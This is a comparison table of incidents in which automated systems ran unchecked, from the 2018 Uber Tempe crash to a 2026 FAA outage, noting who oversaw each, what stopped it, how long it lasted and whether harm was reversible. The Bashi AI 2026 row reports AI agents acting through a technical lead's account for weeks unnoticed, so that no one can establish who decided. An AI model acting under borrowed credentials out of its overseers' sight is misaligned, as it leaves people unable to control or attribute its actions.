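|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | A safety driver who was not watching | Nothing before the impact | 5.6 seconds from first detection to impact | No |
| Cruise, 2023 | Remote staff, but nobody in the car | The car finished pulling over | About four seconds of dragging | No |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Traders and exchange staff | A five-second automatic pause in the futures market | About 13 minutes after the large sale began | Partly; exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades |
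| Knight Capital, 2012 | Technology staff with poor information | Staff, after a repair that made it worse | 45 minutes | No; the firm lost $460 million |
| Citigroup, 2022 | A trader and several monitoring teams | Automatic blocks, then the trader | About 14 minutes | No; the bank lost $48 million |
| MiDAS, 2013–2015 | Nobody in some cases, staff bound by the same rules in others | The agency switched off automatic findings | 22 months | Partly, through refunds |
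| Robodebt, 2016–2019 | Staff who passed many notices without proper review | The government ended the scheme | About three years | Partly; it could cancel debts but not the distress |
| Bashi AI, 2026 | A technical lead whose account agents used | Nothing yet; he found the problem by checking records | At least three weeks | The team can revert code but can't establish who decided |
| Amazon, 2025 | Engineers | Manual repairs, partly without a procedure | 2 hours 37 minutes for the address record; over 14 hours in all | Services recovered, but customers lost time and business |
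| Microsoft, 2026 | Engineers | A newly written update | Almost 24 hours | Delayed email arrived, but users lost working time |
| FAA, 2026 | Controllers, managers and a contractor | The contractor blocked two sites | 4 hours 45 minutes until flights resumed | No; passengers had already missed their flights |
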